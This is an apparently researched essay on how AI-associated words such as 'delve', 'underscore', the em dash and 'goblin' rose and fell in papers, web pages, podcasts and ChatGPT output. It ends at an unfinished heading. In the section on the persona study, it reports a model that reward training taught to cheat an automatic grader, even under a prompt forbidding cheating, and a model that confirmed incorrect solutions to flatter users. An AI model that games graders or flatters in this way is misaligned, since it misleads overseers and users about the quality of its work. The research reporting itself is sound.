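If models and authors both change, the words that best reveal model use should change too. In civil engineering, those words changed within a year. In *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer applied the excess-vocabulary method to 149,452 abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers. They searched for the words that best separated the 2024 abstracts from those of 2022, then did the same for 2025.

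| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best common markers | enhance, employ, address, impact, utilize, within | enhance, offer, demonstrate, address, insight |
| Rise since 2022 in abstracts with a common marker | 13.3 points | 25.4 points |
| Rise since 2022 in abstracts with a rare marker | 17.2 points | 28.5 points |
| Estimated share of abstracts influenced by models | 15.3% | 26.9% |

Only "enhance" and "address" appear on both lists of common markers. The final estimate for each year is the average of the two increases above it.

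A word that left the list did not necessarily become rarer. The search selects the best combination of words, so it can drop "utilize" because nearly every abstract that contains it also contains "enhance". Still, anyone who followed only "delve" could have concluded that model use was declining, even though the estimate nearly doubled.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 marker words month by month in 1.8 million articles from other engineering journals. In abstracts, their combined rate rose from 25.9 per 10,000 words in 2022 to a peak of 58.4 in June 2025, then fell to 51.5 by December. Between the first and second halves of 2025, "showcase" fell by 34%, "additionally" by 28%, and "crucial" and "innovative" by 21% each, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. "Delve" hardly affected the total, because it averaged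 only about 8 uses per million words in these journals even after ChatGPT.

The decline after June probably doesn't mean that authors were using language models less. Over the same months, emphatic words such as "clearly" kept rising and cautious ones such as "may" kept falling, as they had since ChatGPT's release. The count from a fixed list of marker words can also fall simply because newer ones aren't on the list. Cokyasar concludes that the mix of favoured words is shifting but cannot tell whether the tools or the authors changed.

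Some well-known markers have not faded. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) searched the full text of articles from the open-access publisher MDPI for 80 terms that ChatGPT had suggested as typical of language models. "Underscore" and its related forms appeared in 0.8% of papers in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. "Enhance" rose from about 28% to 65%. But "furthermore", "moreover" and "thus", which ChatGPT had also suggested, became less common.

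### Words that speed up and words that come and go

A comparison of two years cannot distinguish a word that is still climbing from one that has already peaked. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, addressed this with an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line before an event and another after it. They used 638,937 abstracts, dated up to April 2026, from three areas of arXiv (artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology) and from medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine. For each word, the model is

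***y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T* + error**

where *y* is the word's average rate in a given month and *t* is the number of the month. *I* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and *T* counts the months since. β₁ is therefore the old slope, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. A positive β₃ means that the word started to rise faster or fall more slowly than before. It does not mean that the word is common, or even that it is rising.

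A word that rises sharply and then falls may have a β₃ near or below zero, because a single line through the whole later period misses the peak. The researchers therefore also measured each word's excess in 2023 and 2024, which is its average distance above the old trend extended into those years. They expressed both results in standard deviations of the word's monthly rate before ChatGPT. The table gives the figures for artificial intelligence abstracts.

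| | Change in slope, per year | Excess in 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| across | +6.10 | +3.50 |
| align | +3.14 | +3.17 |
| em dash | +2.35 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| furthermore | −0.87 | +1.11 |
| intricate | −1.26 (not significant) | +7.25 |
| additionally | −1.60 (not significant) | +4.95 |
| delve | −5.52 (not significant) | +12.90 |
| underscore | +4.25 (not significant) | +19.16 |

The numbers for rare words are large partly because those words had varied so little before. "Delve" did not gain more uses than "across" did. "Delve" and "intricate" have a large excess but no lasting acceleration, as expected of words whose use rose and then fell. "Across" has both a large excess and lasting acceleration, and it accelerated in all four collections, as did "align" and "while".

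The em dash followed the opposite pattern to "delve". Its use was not in excess in 2023 and 2024, so most of the rise must have come later, and its use accelerated in all four collections. Sanger and Maurer found no comparable effect in civil engineering abstracts, though they suspect that differences in how publishers encode dashes may have hidden it.

Hubarava and Ineichen do not claim that language models caused any of these changes. They repeated the calculation with false starting dates to see how much November 2022 stood out. For "across" in artificial intelligence abstracts, a false date of January 2021 gave a change in slope of 4.80, compared with 6.10 for the real date. They interpret such results as suggesting that word use was already drifting. But the real date gave the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons they display.

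### Which changes came before a new release?

The timing of the decline in "delve" is the best evidence that authors, rather than GPT-4o, caused it. The decline began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. A new model would also need time to reach authors and affect their abstracts. Geng and Trotta argue that a decline caused by GPT-4o would have started later.

The start date of the decline is somewhat uncertain because Geng and Trotta used a single copy of arXiv's records, in which a revised abstract replaces the original. If someone submitted a paper in March 2024 and rewrote the abstract in July, the July wording counts towards March. Late revisions could therefore make a decline appear to start too early. *Beyond Via* avoided most of this problem by collecting successive copies of the records and keeping only the papers that were new in each. In its introduction, Geng and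 colleagues suggest that some authors may have begun avoiding such words around late 2023 and early 2024. An earlier start would make GPT-4o an even less likely cause of the decline, but it would also rule out the lists published in March and April as the trigger.

Besides GPT-4o, the new models that spring included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, released on 13 March. Authors who switched to a model that used these words less would have lowered the count without editing anything. Switching models seems unlikely to explain an abrupt fall confined to a few conspicuous words, but the arXiv data cannot exclude it. Editing by authors remains the more convincing explanation for the first months.

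From the summer of 2024 onwards, the decline could reflect changes in the models or writers' fear of being caught using them, and the case for a change in the models becomes stronger. In the full papers that Bekkerman and colleagues studied, the five words that most clearly rose and then fell were "delve", "realm", "endeavor", "signify" and "intricate". "Endeavor" and "signify" were not among the words highlighted in the spring 2024 papers that Geng and Trotta cite, so fear of being caught is a weaker explanation for their decline. Bekkerman and colleagues mention both updated models and growing public awareness.

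"Additionally" was still rising in 2024, and Geng and Trotta attributed this to such common words not arousing suspicion. But by late 2025 it was falling quickly in engineering abstracts, which is harder to explain if authors avoid only conspicuous words. Either authors had become wary of much more ordinary words, or newer models had stopped producing them.

The engineering journals give a rough date for that change. Their marker words clearly exceeded the old trend only in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, because writing, review and publication take time. With a similar delay, the decline after the June 2025 peak would reflect manuscripts from around the start of 2025. GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released in August 2025, came too late to start that decline. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came early enough, as did DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. But people had also been publicly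 discussing AI vocabulary for a year by then, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

The order of events is more informative for "via" and "beyond" in titles. Both words rose above their earlier trends from 2025, after the release of DeepSeek V3, and newer models tend to use them when writing titles. Authors had no obvious reason, apart from the influence of language models, to use either word more.

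Publicity does not fully explain the decline of "delve", because researchers had also singled out "underscore", which did not decline with it. According to Kousha and Thelwall's *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59% of the papers that contained "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. But in 2025 "delve" dropped sharply, while "underscore" reached more than a fifth of MDPI's papers and stood about 2,600% above its expected level in civil engineering abstracts. Authors may have learned to delete "delve" but not "underscore", or newer models may have dropped only "delve".

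## Web pages, Wikipedia edits and everyday speech

ChatGPT's marker words also spread across the wider web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 490,000 English pages for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. They drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, made between January 2021 and July 2026.

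Open Pangram, a freely available detector, scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and a score of 0.2 or more counted as a flag. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of all pages, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. It also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so the lowest figures are mostly false positives.

The researchers also counted four features per 10,000 words: em dashes, Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list), 27 listed words and phrases, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y". The last column of the table gives the share of .com pages that the detector flagged.

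| | Em dashes | Oxford commas | Listed vocabulary | "Not just X" | Flagged .com pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 11.94 | 0.87 | 1.63% |
| Late 2023 | 4.20 | 42.57 | 21.42 | 1.88 | 2.76% |
| Early 2024 | 5.32 | 46.25 | 25.66 | 1.90 | 3.76% |
| Late 2024 | 4.58 | 44.06 | 23.56 | 2.08 | 4.70% |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 24.79 | 2.52 | 5.48% |
| Late 2025 | 8.58 | 51.08 | 28.15 | 2.72 | 6.64% |
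| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 26.02 | 2.36 | 9.35% |

Pew's essay reports that use of the listed words more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Nearly all of this increase had happened by early 2024, according to the half-yearly figures. After that, their rate stayed between about 24 and 28, while em dashes rose from 5.32 to 11.19 and the flagged share of .com pages grew two and a half times.

### Fewer listed words per AI page?

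If AI text kept spreading but the listed words did not, each AI-written page may now contain fewer of them. Pew does not draw this conclusion, but a rough calculation shows how large the change might be. If the early 2023 rate of 11.94 was the human baseline, the excess over it was 13.7 in early 2024 and 14.1 in early 2026. The AI share was two and a half times as large by early 2026, so the excess would have risen to about 34 if AI pages had kept using the words at the same rate. On these assumptions, the excess per AI page fell by nearly 60%.

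That figure is unreliable because the two series cover different pages. The word counts include only pages with a known publication date after 30 November 2022, while the .com figures include pages of any age. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

The early sample is also small. The four domain types Pew lists (.com, .org, .edu and .gov) supplied about 23,000 pages in the first half of 2023. Perhaps 2,300 to 3,500 had dates, and the word counts included only those from the preceding few months. Between the first and second halves of 2023, Oxford commas rose by a quarter and em dashes fell by about as much. Some of the jump in vocabulary may therefore reflect a different mix of pages.

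It is also unclear whether the AI share of the dated pages kept growing, although it almost certainly did across the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. They criticise Pew for relying on the uncorrected results of one detector and for sampling only English pages. But they also note that Graphite found the AI share of newly published English articles roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. If the same was true of Pew's dated pages, the flat vocabulary count over that year would need no special explanation.

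In that case, though, the 78% rise in em dashes over the same year would need explaining. Comparing em dashes directly with the listed words avoids estimating the share of AI text. Pew's dated pages had 21 em dashes for every 100 listed words in early 2024 and 43 in early 2026. Because the two did not move together, growth in the amount of AI text cannot fully explain the change. The counts don't show whether models changed or people began deleting the better-known words.

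A 2026 snapshot can still include text generated in 2023, so newly written pages may contain fewer of the listed words than the average suggests. Because Pew's list is fixed, it misses words that have since become common in newer models' output. It also includes common words such as "key", "significant" and "essential". Pew publishes only the combined rate for all the listed words, which might barely change even if "delve" disappeared.

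The initial rise also appeared in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of sentences from 2020–2021 news articles and compared its endings with the real ones. For each language, he picked the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the frequency of these words in news text rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words the model did not overuse fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight.

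Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 of the languages. In the English test, "emphasize" appeared in the opening words of 5,180 of the model's 100,000 continuations and 16 of the human ones. The news data end in 2024, which is too early to show whether these words later declined as "delve" did in English.

### The Wikipedia editors' field guide

Wikipedia editors have tried to date individual words. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia, maintains a field guide called *Signs of AI writing*. The guide sorts marker words into three periods, each named after an OpenAI model.

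| Period | Model | Some of the words listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | additionally, boasts, delve, intricate, meticulous, tapestry, testament |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, crucial, enhance, fostering, pivotal, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 onwards | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |

"Delve" appears only in the first period. According to the guide, ChatGPT overused it in 2023 and early 2024, then the word became less frequent later that year and dropped sharply in 2025. "Underscore" appears in the first two periods but not the third.

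The full lists shrink from 19 entries to 12 and then to four. All 19 entries from the GPT-4 period are also on Pew's list, but only four of Pew's 27 match an entry from the GPT-5 period. If the editors are right, Pew has mostly been counting words typical of older models, which would help explain why its vocabulary figure stopped rising.

The newer habits that editors describe are harder to measure by counting single words. Editors associate text from 2025 onwards with a tendency to stress that a subject is notable, by listing the media outlets that have covered it or using phrases such as "independent coverage". Articles about people and businesses often mention an active social media presence. The task may explain some of this, because chatbots asked for a Wikipedia article tend to echo Wikipedia's own guidelines.

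FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an October 2025 version of Wikipedia's guide, which lists "very common patterns observed over many thousands of instances of AI-generated text". This kind of expert observation has some advantages. Editors can see the date of every revision, and some revisions include text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as a remark about its "last knowledge update", which leaves little doubt that the passage came from a chatbot.

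But the guide gives no rates or human baseline for its three periods, and editors rarely know which model produced a passage. They may attribute text to GPT-4o because of its date when it came from Claude or an older GPT model. Editors who search for "tapestry" will also find only the AI text that contains the word, which makes the list seem more reliable than it is. The guide presents its periods as approximate. It also cites academic studies of marker words, so its dating of "delve" doesn't independently confirm their findings.

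Writers can also read the guide, and those who submit AI-generated articles have good reason to remove the best-known signs first, because English Wikipedia now bans such articles (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026). A word could therefore drop off the editors' lists even if models still use it often.

In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted words in yearly copies of articles in eight subject areas from 2018 to 2025 and found that "crucial" and "additionally" had become more common. To estimate the overall effect of LLMs, they had GPT-4o mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles, noted which words it added or removed, and looked for the same changes across Wikipedia. The estimated influence was about 1% in some subjects, though it varied with the choice of words.

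A low figure is unsurprising, because most of those articles existed before ChatGPT. The share can be higher among new articles. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the non-profit Wiki Education ran a detector on 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022, and that the detector flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT.

### Marker words in podcasts

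The field guide also warns that people are starting to speak and write more like language models, which would shift the human baseline.

Speech can test this only if it is unscripted. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia (2024)* found an unusual rise in words typical of ChatGPT in machine-learning conference talks, but conference speakers often prepare their wording. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts (2026)* raises the possibility that politicians also read from manuscripts written by a model. The Reuters Institute reports that British MPs and journalists have noticed more parliamentary speeches opening with "I rise to speak", and that some of them blame ChatGPT.

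In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied conversational podcasts about science and technology, whose speakers were likely to have encountered AI text early. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after, totaling 22.1 million words. Of 34 marker words from earlier research, 20 occurred in the transcripts. The researchers also tracked 87 synonyms for comparison.

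| Uses per million words | Before 2022 | After 2022 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | no |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | yes |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | yes |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | yes |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | yes |

Fourteen of the 20 words rose and six fell. In a weighted average that limits the influence of common words, the marker words rose by about 23% and the synonyms by about 3%, which was not statistically significant. But the combined rate of the 20 words rose by only 4%, from 214 uses per million before 2022 to 223 afterwards. Without "align" and "significant", the total would have fallen, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values.

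Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied 21% of the sample's words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, because its episodes became longer. Some of the change could therefore come from the vocabulary of Fridman and his guests.

In the latest version of their study, Yakura and colleagues use a far larger sample of 824,634 English episodes up to April 2026. They kept only conversations between at least two people and used an audio classifier to exclude speech that sounded scripted. For each marker word, they built a comparison series, called a synthetic control, from words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They weighted these words so that their combined frequency closely followed that of the marker word before ChatGPT's release. Any later gap between the two series is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

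Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted from the comparison series, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business, though the result for education was not quite significant. The word became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

The researchers also tested 3,535 words and found that those ChatGPT favoured most tended to rise most in frequency. Of the top 36, 28 increased, 13 of them clearly. Half of the top group peaked at roughly 50% or more above the comparison level.

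### Were the words already rising?

Many of these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, as Juzek and Ward found in scientific abstracts. Anderson and colleagues consider it a real possibility that people would have adopted them anyway, as English speakers adopted "touch base" and "awesome" in the 2000s. Models may have learned words that were already in fashion and then sped up their spread. Comparing only two periods cannot show whether an increase is new or continues an earlier trend.

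The podcast study with the synthetic controls deals with this better. The researchers matched each word to a comparison series with a similar earlier trend, so a word that kept rising at its old pace should stay close to that series. They also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, each early enough that the 18 months after it ended before ChatGPT appeared. The average change in trend for the 36 most favoured words was close to zero at those dates and clearly positive at the real one. A steady trend cannot easily explain that result, although ChatGPT may still have amplified the use of words that were just coming into fashion.

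Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that people pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, but an effect measured after three minutes doesn't show that they form a lasting habit.

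Spoken use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below the comparison series in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of all subjects. People deleting the word from drafts cannot be the cause, because nobody edits a spontaneous conversation. If speakers were only hearing "delve" less often because newer models had dropped it, their use should have drifted back towards its old level. A fall below that level suggests that they had begun to avoid the word. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic (2026)* proposes a similar sequence, in which people adopt a model's word, come to recognise it as a sign of AI, and then avoid it. The comparison becomes less certain with time, however, and the plausible range for the sample of all subjects is 7% to 57% below.

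Not every word followed this pattern. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels in speech, while "underscore" declined. The verb "underscore" never occurred in the 22.1 million words that Anderson and colleagues collected. Its steep rise in scientific papers therefore probably comes from text that models wrote or revised rather than from a new habit among researchers.

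Forms of "delve" became about 27 times as common in PubMed abstracts. If researchers' own writing had changed only as much as podcasters' speech, their use of the word would have risen by just 44%, so changing human habits would explain little of the increase. For common words, a much smaller proportional change in human use could distort estimates of AI use. "Crucial" and "potential", two of the common words with the largest excess in abstracts, did not become more frequent in the smaller podcast study. If academic prose has changed in the same way as speech, human habits have not inflated the estimates based on those two words.

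## Chat records and the spread of "goblin" in OpenAI's models

Saved chatbot conversations preserve the model's words before anyone edits them. In the mixture identity, the chatbot's side of a conversation has a model share *s* of 1 and a survival fraction *k* of 1, so the observed rate is *m*, the model's own rate. That rate still depends on what users ask for, because a request for help with code gets different words than a request for a fairy tale. If programmers move to a new release first, the counts for the old and new releases will differ even if both models respond to the same requests in the same way.

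### What the public collections contain

*WildChat*, the best-known public collection of chat records, is too old to show most of the changes described so far. It contains 1 million timestamped conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. According to Ai2, the research institute that hosts the collection, the conversations come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A researcher could compare how often those two models used "delve", but could not find out when later releases dropped it. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, covers more models but dates from 2023.

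Newer collections have other limits. According to *chatgpt usage*, The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive and analysed the 47,000 in English from June 2024 onwards. People choose which conversations to share, so these may not be typical. The newspaper sorted them by topic and did not report vocabulary by model. *ShareChat* (2025) covers chatbots from several companies, but none of its three demonstrations of the data counts words by model version.

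There is therefore little public evidence of this kind. Wu and colleagues reviewed research and public discussion up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. They want researchers to count a model's reasoning separately from its final answers.

A recent study of swearing shows why that separation matters. The evaluation firm Vals searched transcripts from 102 models for a short list of swear words, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). Vals found none in 88 of the models, but more than 8% of the transcripts from Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro contained them. Swear words were more common in models trained after July 2026 than in earlier ones, and almost always appeared in the reasoning. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. The study counts words by model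 in unedited text, but that text comes from test runs rather than ordinary chats. A user who saw only the answers would rarely notice the swearing.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares OpenAI's chat models by broader traits. On its scale, where GPT-4o is 0, the use of bold and italics fell from 0.69 in GPT-5's chat model to −0.50 in GPT-5.1's. Humour barely changed, from 0.01 to −0.01, although GPT-5.1 was the release in which OpenAI first clearly saw a growing habit of joking about goblins.

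### Counting goblins in ChatGPT

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can count words in its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. A reply might call a software bug a little goblin.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

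OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so the rise in "goblin" could have been from 4 mentions per million replies to 11, or from 400 to 1,100. It also does not say whether it counted mentions per reply or per word. GPT-5.1's chat model was much less wordy than GPT-5's by the measure in *Feedback Forensics*, so if OpenAI counted per reply, the rise per word may have been larger than the reported one.

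The habit did not alarm the company at first. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4, and creature words became even more common. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. OpenAI investigated again and found that the words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Under its standing instructions, the model was to be a playful and wise mentor, enjoy the world's strangeness and undercut pretension with playful language.

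Nerdy supplied only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses supplied the other 33.3%. The ratio of the two rates is

**(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78**

On average, a Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as a response elsewhere. The personality alone may not account for the whole difference, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and once a goblin has appeared in a conversation, both sides may keep referring to it. But a general fashion for the word among ChatGPT's users would not explain why the mentions were so concentrated in Nerdy responses.

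### How OpenAI found the reward

The word had become more common from one release to the next, which led OpenAI to suspect the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to search answers the models had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither word.

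The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same task without them. Comparing answers to the same task matters because creature words might otherwise seem to raise scores merely because they appeared in easier tasks.

The company does not say how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16. If creature words made no difference and each dataset's result were a coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance.

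Still, an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too, so the reward could have favoured the general tone rather than the word itself. OpenAI could test this by replacing only "goblin" with a neutral noun and scoring the answer again. Its account does not mention such a test.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it did not immediately explain why goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked both words during training, with and without those instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model.

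The habit could spread and still look like a problem with one personality. Suppose, in an invented example, that mentions under Nerdy tripled from 78 to 234 per 100,000 responses, while mentions elsewhere tripled from 1 to 3. Nerdy's rate would still be 78 times as high, even though goblins had become more common both under Nerdy and elsewhere.

The parallel rise is good evidence for transfer, but something else in the same training run could have made the words more common in both conditions. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI does not report one.

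Experiments with smaller models suggest that a verbal habit learned under one set of instructions can spread to others, but does not always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on example answers that all contained "goblin", each time under a fixed set of instructions. When the instructions were just "You are a helpful assistant", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under those instructions and 50.5% under others. When training used a "playful mentor" prompt, the goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts, so the habit was mostly confined to the prompt used in training.

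That seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, since Nerdy was also a playful mentor. But Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in their goblin experiment, while OpenAI's explanation involves rewards. In a separate test, they used rewards to train a model on programming problems under one prompt, and it learned to cheat the automatic grader. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. A habit learned from rewards can therefore appear under instructions very different from those used in training.

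Earlier training also affected how widely a trait spread. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any special instructions. Under other prompts, they then taught it to respond to a correct proposed solution by praising the user and then solving the problem itself, and tested how often it confirmed incorrect solutions. The flattery spread more widely than in a model without the goblin training. The gap in how often the model confirmed incorrect solutions under the training prompt and under other prompts was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. A commercial model goes through many such stages, which may make its personalities harder to keep separate.

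### From rewarded answers to training examples

OpenAI believes that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts, the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as example answers for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples to produce the word more readily, and its next rollouts contain more of it.

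Because of the fourth step, a later model can learn from the example answers to mention goblins, even if it is never rewarded for it and no one selects a nerdy personality.

OpenAI has more evidence for some parts of the loop than for others. It measured how much the reward favored these words and how their use rose during training. It also searched the SFT data for its next release, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. To show how much these examples affected the model, OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without them, and it does not describe such a comparison.

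### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI took four measures, which acted on different parts of the process.

| Measure | Timing | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality | Mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4 | The instructions that users could select |
| Removed the reward that favoured creature words | No date given, but after GPT-5.5's training had begun | Later reinforcement learning |
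| Filtered training data containing creature words | No date given, but after GPT-5.5's training had begun | The examples available to later models |
| Told Codex to avoid creatures | During testing of GPT-5.5, before 29 April 2026 | Answers in Codex |

Retiring the Nerdy setting made the word "goblin" less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers and required no change to the model. Judging by the shares OpenAI published, the overall rate would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had received answers with the same goblin rate as everyone else's. Someone counting words in chat logs could easily have mistaken this drop for the effect of a newly trained model.

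GPT-5.5 then used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, so its users could not have caused the increase by selecting it. OpenAI attributes the increase to having begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The model could have learned to use the words from the reward, the example answers or both, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

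Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction as a stopgap. The instruction banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, and other animals and creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo reports that the instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex's prompt, which contained the ban twice, on GitHub. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

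The length of the list makes sense, because a ban on "goblin" alone might have produced more gremlins, much as "highlight" could replace "underscore" in an abstract. But an instruction does not change the model, so GPT-5.5 may still mention creatures wherever the instruction is absent. The instruction may not have worked completely in Codex either. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins and gremlins after the update meant to curb them.

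Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine such a habit during training. They penalized the model when its answers without special instructions moved away from those it gave before training. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins when prompted as a "helpful assistant", the average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high, at 61.0%. A developer could use this method to keep a playful personality without letting its vocabulary spread, though nobody has shown that it would have worked for OpenAI's much larger models.

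### What outsiders could check

The cause of "goblin" is better documented than that of any other lexical habit. OpenAI had the training scores, the example answers and real users' conversations, while researchers studying "delve" have mostly had to infer its history from published text. The rise of "goblin" was drift, because nobody at the company set out to produce it, while the remedies were deliberate suppression. But this is only one habit, and OpenAI has not released the data behind its account. The method also works best for unusual words. A word like "significant" would be harder to trace, because good answers contain it for many ordinary reasons.

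One person tested the models independently shortly before OpenAI gave its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking five releases each question ten times through OpenAI's API. The table shows how many of the ten answers named or mentioned a goblin.

| Question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A creature that starts with "g" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
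| Same question, with Codex's instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Same question, with Codex's instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What to discuss about fantasy and adventure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goblins appeared most often in GPT-5.2's output and never in GPT-5.5's. The author took this as evidence that preference training had not caused the mentions, and leaned towards the view that coding personas sometimes triggered them.

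The test is too small to support that conclusion. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, ten attempts would produce none about 90% of the time, but users would notice that rate across millions of conversations. Asking for a favourite word is also a poor way to test whether a model uses goblins as metaphors when explaining something else. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also mentions that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had seen the habit in its own traffic. That partly supports OpenAI's claim that the habit was real, but not its account of the cause.

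### Why goblins?

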